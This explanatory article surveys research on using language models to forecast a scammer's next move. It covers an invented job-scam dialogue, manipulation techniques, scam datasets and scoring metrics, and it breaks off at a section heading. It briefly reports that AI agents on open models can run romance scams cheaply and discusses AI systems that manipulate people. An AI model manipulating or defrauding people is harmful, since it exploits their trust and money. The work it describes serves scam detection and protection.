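# Forecasting a manipulator's next move with language models

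## What it means to forecast a manipulator's next move

A manipulator tries to steer another party, the target, by deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness. Forecasting the manipulator's next move means reading the start of their conversation and predicting what the manipulator will do next. The target is usually a person, but sometimes an AI agent acting for one. Researchers have begun to give this task to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the direct evidence comes from scams, where the conversation usually heads towards one recognisable demand for money, data or compliance. Studies of persuasion, online conversations that turn hostile and simple repeated games provide further evidence.

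In an invented example, Ruth is looking for work and has put her CV online. In turn one, a man who gives his name as Daniel writes that he recruits for a large delivery company and has a data-entry job she could do from home, at well above the usual rate. In turn two, Ruth says she is interested and asks what the work involves. Daniel sends a long, warm reply in turn three. He says that her experience is just what the team needs and that the dozens of people he has placed there love it, then asks her to fill in a short form. Ruth returns the form in turn four and asks when she could start. In turn five, Daniel tells her that she has the job. He says he has talked his manager into holding a place for her, but only two places remain and the list closes tonight. He begins another message before Ruth can answer.

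After the first five turns, a good guess is that Daniel will ask for a fee, and he does. In turn six he asks for $150 that night towards a work laptop, which he says the company will refund with her first wages. But he could as easily have asked for her bank details or a photograph of her passport, or suggested moving to a different app. He could also have asked for nothing and spent another day on friendly talk. The first five turns don't rule out any of these moves.

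### Four jobs that look alike

A model that has read as far as turn five could be asked four different questions about Daniel, and answering one well doesn't mean it will answer the others well.

The most familiar task is detection, which means deciding whether a conversation is manipulative. A competent detector might flag this one at turn three without having to predict what Daniel will ask for.

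Tracking means estimating how close a conversation has come to the decisive demand, when the manipulator tries to collect. The estimate changes from turn to turn as the conversation escalates towards that demand. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracker for the messaging service LINE. A language model identifies which of seven stages a romance scam has reached, then explains the stage to the user and gives advice. A tracker can also output a number. In *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made from victims' reports, models estimate the probability that the scammer's next turn brings the final stage. For Ruth at turn five, the correct output is something like "very soon", but a tracker doesn't predict whether the manipulator will ask for a fee or a passport.

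In this example, predicting the next action means predicting the fee, a concrete prediction that can be checked against turn six.

The remaining job is to infer what Daniel thinks. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from that. A reader with a good theory of mind might say that Daniel believes Ruth is eager, because she asked about a start date before she asked about a contract, and that he means to get the money before she talks to anyone. All of that may be true, but an evaluator can confirm only the fee from turn six, and the reasoning behind it remains as uncertain as before.

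A forecaster that has seen a thousand job scams can predict that Daniel will ask for a fee because job scams often end that way, without representing anything about his beliefs. A high score on predicting next actions is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. A high score on theory of mind is also only a partial reason to trust the forecast, because a forecaster that correctly infers that Daniel wants money must still decide whether he will ask for the fee or the bank details.

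### Which conversations count

Daniel is an easy case because he lies about almost everything. Other cases are harder to classify, and people who study manipulation disagree about what counts.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the target can examine and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They distinguish manipulation from coercion, which removes options by force, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented. They count deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

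Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, sorts most accounts into three rough groups: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, because the target can hardly fail to notice them. Accounts based on trickery do not cover charm or emotional blackmail very well, and accounts based on pressure leave out much trickery.

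One solution is to accept all three, as Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) do in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They call an AI system's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the system bypassed the person's deliberation, induced a faulty mental state or threatened a penalty. They concede that this definition is broad. It can include a story that plays on the emotions, or a joke that depends on a moment's false belief. It also doesn't require the system to intend anything, though many people would expect a definition of manipulation to do so.

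In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list four points on which definitions of manipulation vary: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it had intent, whether the influence was covert and whether it did harm. They would say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, but they report no consensus on how to establish that.

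The dispute matters less to a forecaster than it might seem. Annotators can look for traces of deception, pressure and the exploitation of weakness in a transcript, whereas intent and harm lie at least partly outside it. If "Daniel" turned out to be software whose intentions nobody could agree on, it would be much harder to say what he thinks, but the forecaster would still be predicting the same thing, which is what he does in turn six.

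### Actions and the techniques behind them

An action is what the manipulator concretely does in a turn, such as Daniel asking for $150. A technique is the psychological tactic that makes the action likely to work, in this case the deadline of a list that closes tonight. The two vary independently. Daniel could have presented the same $150 as a formality for every new colleague, or used the same deadline to get a passport photograph.

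A manipulator often uses several techniques in a single action. In one example, a scammer tells the victim that a bank account will soon be suspended unless the victim verifies it through a link. Sun and colleagues, who give the example, label this one move as urgency, fear and a trust-building pretext.

The table gives the nine techniques on their list. *PsyScam* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original list for labelling scam reports. Six of the techniques come from Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion and two from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. The ninth, Pretext and Trust, comes from a theory of when people judge a message by surface cues such as friendliness instead of by its content. The table uses the slightly later names from *PreScam*, where "Evoking Social Norms", for instance, replaces "Reciprocity".

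| Technique | What it works on | In Ruth's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People tend to obey authorities and trust credible figures | Daniel speaks for a large company |
| Phantom Riches | Desire for a big gain overrides judgement | Pay well above the usual rate |
| Fear and Intimidation | Fear of loss or punishment crowds out thought | Absent; a caller who threatens arrest uses it |
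| Liking | People say yes to those they like | Warmth, and praise for her experience |
| Urgency and Scarcity | Things seem worth more when they are about to run out | Two places, and a list that closes tonight |
| Pretext and Trust | A made-up story lends the source credibility | The tale of the recruiter who found her CV |
| Evoking Social Norms | People feel they should be kind and repay favours | He talked his manager into holding a place |
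| Consistency | People act in line with what they have already done | A short form first, a payment later |
| Social Proof | People follow what others do | Dozens of happy recruits |

The categories overlap. Daniel's claim to be a recruiter fits both Authority and Pretext and Trust, and two careful annotators could disagree about whether it belongs in one or both, though they would probably agree that he asked for $150. Labeling techniques requires interpretation that labeling actions mostly doesn't, so a forecaster's score on techniques depends partly on how the annotators interpreted them.

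Techniques have the advantage that scammers reuse them across very different stories, as *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) reports. Government and legal scams rely on authority and fear, while scams in the name of a charity or a relative make more use of social norms. Appeals to credibility appear in nearly every scenario. This matters when judging a forecaster, because a model that always predicts an appeal to credibility will nearly always be right but will give the target almost no information.

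The strategy space consists of the actions, the techniques and the orders in which a manipulator can arrange them. Nine techniques alone allow 511 combinations in a single turn (two to the ninth power, less the empty set). Most of these would make no sense in practice, but several usually would, as the alternatives to Daniel's fee suggest.

A forecast of the manipulator's next move does not predict what Ruth will do. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The setting was milder than a scam, for ethical reasons, but the result is still a reason not to conclude that Ruth will probably pay just because three techniques are forecast.

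### What a language model does with an unfinished conversation

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on a large amount of text. Given Ruth's conversation up to turn five, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After a few dozen rounds, the software has generated a complete turn six, a new message from Daniel.

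That message is one of many that the model could have produced. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of producing a request for a fee, 30% for bank details and 20% for a passport. Each run produces only one of these requests, and all three are equally fluent, so the reader can't tell how likely each one was. To estimate the probabilities, a researcher can run the model many times and count how often each action appears, or ask it to list likely actions with a probability for each. The researcher has to count actions rather than wordings, because "there is a small refundable deposit" and "please send $150 for the laptop" share no words but are both requests for a fee.

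Writing a continuation is therefore different from forecasting one, and models can struggle even with the writing. Ma and colleagues gave eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, the opening of a real scam message and a list of techniques to use in the rest. The continuations contained exactly the listed techniques in 25% to 34% of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because one extra technique counted as failure and the labels came from another language model that tended to find more techniques than were there. But these models plainly did not reproduce a scammer's methods just by continuing in a scammer's voice.

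Researchers use language models to forecast in two main ways. In a zero-shot test, they give the model instructions and the conversation but no solved examples, which measures what it can do from its general training alone. In fine-tuning, they first train the model further on examples of the task, such as hundreds of conversations whose endings are known. This extra training can do a lot to make up for a model's smaller size and more limited general training. Ma and colleagues tested models on naming the techniques in complete scam reports. A version of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on labelled reports, found 90% of the techniques that annotators had marked, while GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model working from a prompt, found 72%. The techniques they named were correct about equally often, 84% of the time for RoBERTa and 83% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models were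 identifying techniques in text they had in full, which is easier than predicting what comes next.

### Why the warning has to come early

Forecasting a manipulator's next move is useful in practice because little of the help available to victims comes in time to matter. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, put reported scam losses in the United States at a record $15.9 billion. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high*, drew on interviews with almost five dozen victims and found that they have little recourse once the money has gone. One of them, a widower called Simon, lost $800,000 to a fictitious woman he had met online. He said that his reports to the local police and the FBI came to nothing. Another scammer contacted him next, offering to help him recover his losses for a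 further payment.

A warning can help Ruth only between turn five and the payment, which is one evening at most. In that time, a detector can tell her that something is wrong, while a forecaster could tell her what to expect, such as "he is about to ask you for money". When the request arrives, it may confirm a suspicion she would otherwise have dismissed. The forecast has to be right often enough for this to work, because a warning about money does little for Ruth if Daniel then asks for her passport.

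Daniel may also be an AI agent. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) found that, in a simulated online environment, agents running on mid-sized open-source models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. The safety features of frontier models remained effective, and very small models were not capable enough. With costs that low, a manipulator can afford to keep many more conversations going and be patient in each.

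## Setting up the forecasting task

To test a forecaster on Daniel, a researcher needs a record of what he wrote, a rule for dividing it into actions, and a point at which the model stops reading. The researcher must also decide how much of the rest the model should predict, and in what form. These decisions affect what a good score means. Sun and colleagues made each of them for *PreScam*, and several of their choices make the task easier than the one Ruth would need done.

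### Where the conversations come from

Sun and colleagues started with 177,989 reports published between February 2024 and November 2025 on Scam Tracker, the Better Business Bureau's website for reporting scams. Most were not useful for forecasting. One reads, in full, "I was not paid for the work that I done." The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to select 25,402 reports, about one in seven, that described several exchanges between scammer and victim. They then dropped cases with fewer than two rounds of engagement, which left 13,007, and removed empty or malformed records, which left 11,573. Job scams like Daniel's are the largest of the 20 categories, at 31.6%.

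Another model, MiniMax-2.5, turned each report into a conversation with three stages. Initial Contact is a short summary of how the scammer reached the victim. Engagement is a series of rounds, each containing an action by the scammer, at least one of the nine techniques and, if the report gives it, the victim's response. Termination is a short summary of how the scam ended. Given a further prompt, the model then checked its work against the report and corrected it.

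Suppose Ruth reports Daniel a month later. She writes that a fake recruiter found her CV online, flattered her, rushed her with a made-up deadline and got $150 out of her for a laptop. A model could turn this into a record with one round of flattery labelled Liking and one of pressure labelled Urgency and Scarcity. The record would fit her report, but it wouldn't represent the conversation very well, because the report leaves out the short form and her question about a start date, which may have shown Daniel that she was ready to be asked for money. The report also calls the recruiter fake and the deadline made-up, which Ruth did not know at turn five.

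Research on memory suggests that missing turns are a bigger problem than invented ones. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, speakers accurately recalled 29.83% of the ideas in a conversation after a brief delay, and the people they addressed recalled 22.86%. Only 4.15% of what participants wrote down was inaccurate. Unlike the participants, Ruth can scroll back through her messages if Daniel hasn't deleted them.

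Hindsight affects which details victims report. *In their own words* reports that some fraud victims, when asked how they could have prevented the fraud, said they should have paid more attention to signals that were there. A victim who looks back this way may fill a report with warning signs and leave out the friendly talk that hid them. A forecaster would then read an opening that looks more like a scam than the one the victim saw.

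The human quality check could not catch this because the reviewers could not see what the scammer had written. Three PhD-level reviewers scored 200 of the *PreScam* records, giving up to two points each for the technique labels, the summaries, the division into rounds and the accuracy of the quotations. The average total was 7.10 out of 8 before the model corrected its work and 7.37 afterwards. Technique labels scored lowest, at about 1.6 out of 2 even after correction. These good scores measure how well a record follows the victim's report, and even the field for the scammer's "verbatim" action holds the victim's words about it.

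Call transcripts avoid the problem of memory. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 571 phone scams from records released by the Korean police, with 48,229 utterances in their original order. It also includes conversations in which a genuine police officer summons someone, so it can test whether a model wrongly suspects an honest caller. *PreScam* contains no honest conversations. However, every scammer in the Korean data pretends to be from the prosecutors' office, so a model trained on it may predict recruiters' moves poorly.

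Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) report in *Victim as a Service* that hardly any complete transcripts of slower scams exist. They built CHATTERBOX, a system in which a language model poses as a possible victim on social media and waits for scammers to write. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, it conversed with 568 scammer accounts. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and payment details typically appeared only after about 75 messages. The conversations in *PreScam* average 3.87 rounds of engagement. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because one round can condense many messages and CHATTERBOX avoided scams with an immediate demand. Still, a forecaster tested on *PreScam* never has to process a week of uneventful small talk.

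Posing as a victim has its own drawbacks. The invented victim never pays, so the record usually ends where Ruth's losses would begin. Many scammers also don't reply when the defender writes first, and those who do may differ from the rest. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) reports that only 48.7% of scammers replied to the opening message in a deployment of more than 2,600 attempts.

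The test set in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) combines real exchanges from public forums, kept nearly verbatim, with 18 scam conversations written by ChatGPT 5.4 and 150 harmless ones. Some of the real exchanges come from scam-baiting forums, where people string scammers along. These people are unlikely to answer Daniel as Ruth would.

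Researchers can also have language models play both parts. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, as scammer and victim in English and Chinese. This gave them 18,648 dialogues with no missing turns, each capped at ten turns. They left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play the scammer, and state that they weren't trying to approximate real-world behaviour. A forecaster tested on these dialogues predicts what a language model writes when told to act as a scammer, which may be easy for a model trained on similar text. This objection is weaker if the real Daniel is an AI agent, though a criminal's agent would not stop after ten turns.

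In a simple repeated game, such as rock-paper-scissors against a program, the researcher writes the rule the opponent follows. If the program plays rock 60% of the time, the researcher knows the best possible forecast and can tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one. Researchers can't do this with records of Daniel, because nobody knows whether he had a 90% or a 40% chance of asking for a fee. But a game with three moves leaves out the language, and most of the freedom, that make Daniel hard to predict.

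The table shows what a forecaster would get to read if Ruth's conversation came from each kind of source.

| Source | Example | What the forecaster would read | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim reports | Sun and colleagues: 11,573 records | Ruth's account, restructured by a model | The form, the start-date question, her trust at the time |
| Call transcripts | *SCRIPTMIND*: 571 calls | Every word, if Daniel had phoned | Scams that follow another script |
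| A model posing as the victim | Spokoyny and colleagues: 568 accounts | Daniel's real messages to an invented jobseeker | The payment and what follows it |
| Two models in conversation | Yuan and colleagues: 18,648 dialogues | A model's imitation of Daniel | The habits of a real scammer |
| Games with a known opponent | Rock-paper-scissors against a program | A list of past moves | The conversation |

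### What counts as one action

*PreScam* counts a scammer's action only if it has a basis in the report and uses at least one technique. In the earlier example, the threat to suspend a bank account counts, but merely sending a message with a link does not, because it uses no technique. *PreScam* instructs the structuring model to merge such an action into a neighbouring round or move it into the opening or closing summary.

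This rule can remove actions that matter. If Daniel had written "Let's carry on over WhatsApp", an annotator might well find no technique in it, and the request would be dropped from the actions to predict. Spokoyny and colleagues found that scammers asked to move to another app in 63.4% of conversations. A warning that Daniel is about to suggest this would be useful to Ruth, since the move would take her off the platform where they met. The rule also makes the set of actions depend on the technique labels, which the reviewers marked lowest of all the parts of the records.

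Dividing the conversation into rounds causes a different problem. Daniel sends turn six before Ruth can answer turn five. A model that pairs each action with a response could easily combine both turns into one round, in which he announces the deadline and asks for $150. Nobody could then test whether a forecaster that had seen the deadline would predict the fee, because the forecaster would either see both or have to predict both.

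It's also unclear which stage the fee belongs to. Sun and colleagues give asking for payment as an example of the termination stage, but their instructions to the structuring model describe the last stage as the final result, such as the victim losing money or the scammer disappearing. Daniel's request could therefore appear as an Engagement action in one record and as part of the closing summary in another. Only Engagement rounds have labelled actions, so in the second case a forecaster that correctly predicts the fee may have no label to match.

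Other datasets use much smaller units. *SCRIPTMIND* gives each utterance one intent, such as stating a false identity or asking whether the person knows about a bank account. Two professional crime profilers assigned the labels, and their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Under this scheme, Daniel's fifth turn would become about four actions: the job offer, the favour from his manager, the two remaining places and the deadline. Predicting the next of these often only requires continuing a speech that has already begun. Scores on units this small can't be compared with scores on whole rounds.

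The most useful thing to predict for a warning is probably the request, meaning whatever Daniel wants Ruth to do next. He might ask her to pay, send a document, open a link, change apps or keep quiet about the job. Annotators can record techniques in a separate field alongside the request and leave that field blank when there are none.

### When the forecast is made

Sun and colleagues start the forecast once the prefix, the part of the conversation the model may see, looks like a scam. The timing matters because a forecast made after turn one would be mostly guesswork and one made after turn six would be too late. They did not use the same turn for every conversation because some scams are recognizable from the first message and others only after several rounds.

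To find that point, they first had GPT-4o-mini label whether each prefix seemed likely to be a scam. They then trained a RoBERTa-based classifier to reproduce those labels and give each prefix a score between 0 and 1. The forecast begins only when the score reaches 0.9. At that threshold the classifier flagged 76.5% of prefixes. GPT-4o-mini had labelled 94.4% of the flagged prefixes as likely scams (the precision), and the classifier found 84.9% of all the prefixes labelled that way (the recall). A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 90.6% of prefixes, with a precision of 90.5%.

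The precision is less impressive than it looks. Together, the three figures imply that GPT-4o-mini labelled about 85% of all prefixes as likely scams, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a precision of about 0.85. Every conversation in the data is a scam, so the classifier can never wrongly flag an honest recruiter, and its precision only measures how well it agrees with GPT-4o-mini about when there was enough evidence.

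The wording of the records may partly explain why so many prefixes looked suspicious. Extracted actions in the published examples begin with phrases such as "The scammer said", so a model that reads them hardly needs to work out that the conversation is a scam. The prompts in the evaluation script also share an opening that describes all the conversations as real scam reports. A forecaster with that information can ignore the possibility that Daniel is a real recruiter.

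In Ruth's case, the classifier's score might pass 0.9 at turn five, when Daniel announces that the list closes tonight, leaving one message before the fee. A forecast at turn three would be more useful, because she has not yet returned the form and has time to look up the company. It would also be much harder, because honest recruiters send warm messages and forms too, and the model would have to allow for the possibility that the next message contains a contract. *PreScam* only tests forecasts made after suspicion has arisen, so its results can't show whether a model would have foreseen the fee while Daniel still seemed genuine.

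Research on online arguments offers a way to test earlier forecasts. The model in *Trouble on the Horizon* (2019) reads a discussion one comment at a time and updates its forecast of whether the discussion will end in a personal attack. It isn't told in advance whether or when an attack will come, a condition researchers call an unknown horizon. Half the discussions in a typical test stay civil, so a model that always predicts an attack does no better than chance.

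*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) argues that estimating the risk and deciding to raise an alarm are separate jobs. Existing systems raise the alarm as soon as the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, even when the argument is about to cool down. The researchers had nine volunteers read discussions one comment at a time and choose after each whether to raise an alarm or see the next comment. In their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of the discussions that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the best available model, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 from 2024. But the volunteers' patience also meant that they caught only 55.6% of the attacks.

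The model's average risk estimate was 0.61 when the volunteers raised an alarm and 0.72 when the model did, so the volunteers were not simply waiting for stronger evidence. Unlike the model, they tended to hold back when the tension was about to fall. A fixed cut-off like the one in *PreScam* can't do this, because it depends only on how the conversation looks so far.

A test built this way for Ruth would mix Daniel's conversation with those of real recruiters, and after each message the model would either make a warning forecast or wait. A friendly day from Daniel may be part of the scam, so waiting would carry a different risk than it does in an argument, where a friendly turn often means the danger has passed.

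### How far the forecast reaches

Sun and colleagues sometimes call their task next-action prediction, but they say in an appendix that it is not restricted to a single step. The model has to predict all of the scammer's remaining actions. In practice the difference is often small. In a sample of 100 cases that they checked by hand, the scammers had an average of 1.99 actions left, and 43 cases had only one.

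The forecasting task has two conditions. In the Unlimited condition, the model reads the prefix and lists any number of future actions, so it must also predict how long the scam will continue. In the Limited condition, the model is also given the exact number of remaining actions and must list that many.

Suppose Daniel asks for $150 in turn six, sends a message from a satisfied "colleague" when Ruth hesitates, and then asks for a photograph of her passport. In the Unlimited condition, a model could list a fee, bank details, a passport, a change of app and a threat to withdraw the offer. Two of its five guesses would be right. In the Limited condition, it would be told that three actions remain and would have to choose which guesses to make. This prevents it from covering every possibility, but the number also gives it information that no one talking to Daniel could have. A model told that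 only one action remains can infer that the scam is almost over and that the decisive demand is probably next.

To forecast everything that remains, the model has to predict Ruth's behaviour as well as Daniel's, because it isn't given her later replies. Daniel sends the colleague's message only because she hesitates. If she had paid at once, he might have gone straight to the passport or asked for a second payment. The record contains only the sequence of events that actually happened.

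Predicting only the next utterance, as in *SCRIPTMIND*, avoids this difficulty, and the prediction can be checked against the next message. But it may be of little use to Ruth, because on many days Daniel's next message will just wish her good night. It would be more useful to forecast his next request, whenever it comes, and to estimate separately how soon he will make it. The *PreScam* task loosely covers forecasting the request, since a model gets credit for predicting the fee wherever it appears in the remaining conversation.

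### Free text or multiple choice

In *PreScam*, the model writes its forecast in its own words, and an LLM judge compares it with the record. Multiple choice is the main alternative. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asks which strategy a persuader will use next and offers four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Marking is simple, and people can take the same test under the same conditions. Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used multiple choice in *DialToM* partly for these reasons, and because they consider both automatic text comparison and LLM judges prone to bias.

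The test's difficulty depends heavily on the wrong options. If Ruth's forecaster has to choose between a $150 fee, a soup recipe, a football score and a complaint about a late parcel, it will choose the fee without understanding anything about Daniel. Yadav and colleagues measured a similar effect in counselling and persuasion dialogues, where models had to pick the real continuation from a description of a speaker's state of mind. At first, the three wrong options, written by GPT-4o, closely resembled the real one. When the researchers replaced them with passages from unrelated parts of the data, the scores of 13 models from 2024 and 2025 rose by 44 to 83 percentage points.

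Careful wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because wrong options can differ from right ones in ways unrelated to the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer in well-known tests without seeing the questions. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, it was right 41% of the time, where guessing would give about 10%. Wrong options written by a language model seem to make this shortcut easier, which is a concern for a forecasting test that relies on them.

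Realistic wrong options can also be hard to rule out. A fair set of options for Ruth would be the fee, her bank details, her passport and a change of app, but after turn five all four are reasonable predictions. Yadav and colleagues had a similar problem. When they had people check that each forecasting question had exactly one correct answer, only 54.3% of the questions passed. Discarding the rest makes marking fairer, but it also removes many of the moments when a conversation could have gone several ways, which is when a forecast is most needed.

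Multiple choice also gives away part of the answer. The options would include a laptop fee, whereas with free text, as in a real conversation, Ruth's forecaster would have to generate that possibility itself. Chandak and colleagues recommend free-text answers, graded by a second model that is given the correct answer. They tested this on mathematics problems, where software can check the results. Even a very small model's grades had an agreement of 0.97 with the software's, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice.

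That result came from questions specific enough to have one correct answer, which Chandak and colleagues say their method needs. The record of a scam shows only what the scammer happened to do. If a model predicts that Daniel will ask for a passport and he asks for $150, the second model will correctly judge that the answers don't match, even if a passport had been the more likely request. A builder can reduce the problem by having the forecaster give a probability for each type of request, including "none of these", and testing it on many conversations. Checking whether a forecaster was right to give a fee request a 50% chance takes hundreds of conversations, because one transcript shows only that Daniel asked for a fee.

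## Scoring a forecast

Suppose that after turn five, Daniel asks Ruth for $150 towards the laptop and, once she has paid, for a photograph of her passport. Two forecasters have read the first five turns. Forecaster A lists six possible moves: asking for a fee, asking for bank details, asking for a passport, suggesting another app, threatening to withdraw the offer, and telling her to keep the job secret. Forecaster B lists only the requests for a fee and bank details. A predicted both moves but made four wrong guesses, while B predicted one and made one wrong guess, so which did better depends on the measure.

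### Hit rate and precision

Hit rate is the share of the manipulator's real later actions that the forecast covers:

hit rate = real actions covered ÷ all real actions

A scores 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 and B scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Hit rate takes no account of wrong guesses. Precision does:

precision = forecast actions that match a real action ÷ all forecast actions

Here A scores 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 and B scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The usual way to combine the two measures is F1, an average that stays close to the lower of them:

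F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

Both forecasters have an F1 of 0.5, although A has a much higher hit rate. A builder who thinks a missed move is worse than a false warning can use F2, a version of F1 that gives hit rate more weight. A then scores 0.71 and B scores 0.5. But Ruth may learn little more from a list of six possibilities than that she should be careful, so the choice of weight should depend on what the warning is for.

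Sun and colleagues calculate the action hit rate for each conversation in *PreScam* and then average over conversations. A conversation with one remaining action therefore counts as much as one with five, and its score can only be 0 or 1. They also report precision but compare models mainly by hit rate. The choice of metric can change the ranking. In the Unlimited condition, where models could list any number of actions, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked second of five on hit rate but last on an F1 score calculated from the published averages.

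The technique hit rate is the same calculation applied to the nine psychological techniques. GPT-4o-mini, the LLM judge, lists the techniques it finds in the whole forecast. The score is the share of the scammer's real techniques that appear on that list. *PreScam* reports no precision for techniques, so naming extra ones doesn't lower the score, and a forecaster that named all nine every time would score 100%.

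Less extreme lists also benefit from this scoring. A forecaster that picked five of the nine techniques at random would score 56% on average, and one that picked the five most common would do better. In the Unlimited condition, the five models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 54% and 60%. Sun and colleagues don't report how many techniques the forecasts contained, so it is unclear whether these scores are above chance, or by how much.

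### What happens when guesses multiply

Precision is supposed to penalise long lists of guesses, but in *PreScam* it doesn't always do so, because the judge counts a forecast action as correct if it matches any real action in the record. Several guesses can therefore match the same real action and all count as correct.

Suppose Forecaster C also makes six guesses: a laptop deposit, an equipment fee, a refundable payment, a registration charge, a security deposit and a bank transfer for the laptop. All six are versions of the $150 request, and the judge is told to ignore differences in wording, amounts and minor details, so all six could count as correct even though C covers only one of Daniel's two moves. The table compares this with one-to-one matching, in which each real action can be matched to only one guess.

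| Forecaster | Hit rate | Precision, any match | F1, any match | Precision, one-to-one | F1, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: six different guesses, two right | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B: two different guesses, one right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: one right guess in six wordings | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Under *PreScam*'s rule, C gets the best F1 of the three for saying one thing six times.

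The published results show signs of repeated guesses. In the Limited condition, the model must list exactly as many actions as the scammer has left. If each guess could match only one action and each action only one guess, precision and hit rate would be equal in every conversation. But average precision is higher than average hit rate for all five models, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Repeated guesses would produce this gap, though other things may also contribute. Models don't always return the number of items requested, and the judge uses a separate prompt for each measure and may be more lenient with one of them.

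Loose matching can also inflate the hit rate, because one guess can match several real actions. If Daniel asked for $150 and later for another $200, "he asks for money" would match both. A vaguer guess, such as "he puts pressure on her to comply", might match almost anything. One-to-one matching limits the credit for such guesses, and a fixed list of request types, such as fee, bank details and identity document, would force the forecaster to be specific.

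Order doesn't affect the score either. Sun and colleagues define the target as an ordered sequence of future actions, but they tell the judge in its prompt that "Order does not matter." If Daniel asks for the money and then the passport, a forecast that reverses the two requests scores the same as one that has them in the right order. The hit rate therefore measures how many of the actions a forecast covers, but not whether the model can predict which one comes next.

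### Similar wording

Researchers can also score a forecast without a judge by comparing its words with those of the record. ROUGE-L, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) for grading summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that series by the number of words in the record gives recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the forecast gives precision. ROUGE-L combines the two, and when they have equal weights, the result is their F1 score.

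Suppose the record is "He asks her to pay $150 for a laptop". The wrong forecast "He asks her to wait a week for a laptop" scores 0.74 because it shares seven words with the record in the same order. A correct forecast, "The recruiter requests a deposit towards work equipment", scores 0.12 because the only word it shares is "a".

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by replacing exact matches with contextual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word from its surroundings. Words used in similar ways have similar numbers, so "deposit" can get partial credit for matching "fee". For each word in the real text, the program finds the most similar word in the forecast, then averages these similarities to get recall. Doing the same from the forecast to the real text gives precision, and the final score is their F1. This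 handles synonyms better, but it still measures how similar the two texts are, so a forecast that the manipulator will request a fee could score well even if the real message requests bank details.

In *PreScam*, both measures move in the opposite direction to the hit rate. When Sun and colleagues told the models how many actions remained, BERTScore and ROUGE-L rose for all five while the action hit rate fell for all five. GPT-4o-mini had the largest fall:

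| GPT-4o-mini's forecasts | Unlimited | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.8593 | 0.8740 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.1446 | 0.2075 |
| Action hit rate | 65.15% | 40.45% |
| Action precision | 71.66% | 59.63% |

Of all the forecasts in the study, the Limited ones have the highest text similarity and the lowest hit rate. Length probably explains much of this. A forecast with the same number of actions as the record has fewer surplus words, which raises text similarity, but also fewer chances to cover what happened, so the lower hit rate alone doesn't prove that the forecasts got worse. But precision also fell, so neither hit rate nor precision supports the improvement that text similarity seems to show.

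ROUGE-L's method could still be useful if researchers applied it to labelled actions. Daniel's real sequence is fee, then passport. If a forecast reverses the two, the longest sequence it shares with the real one is a single action, so it would get half credit, whereas *PreScam* gives it full marks.

### Scoring probabilities

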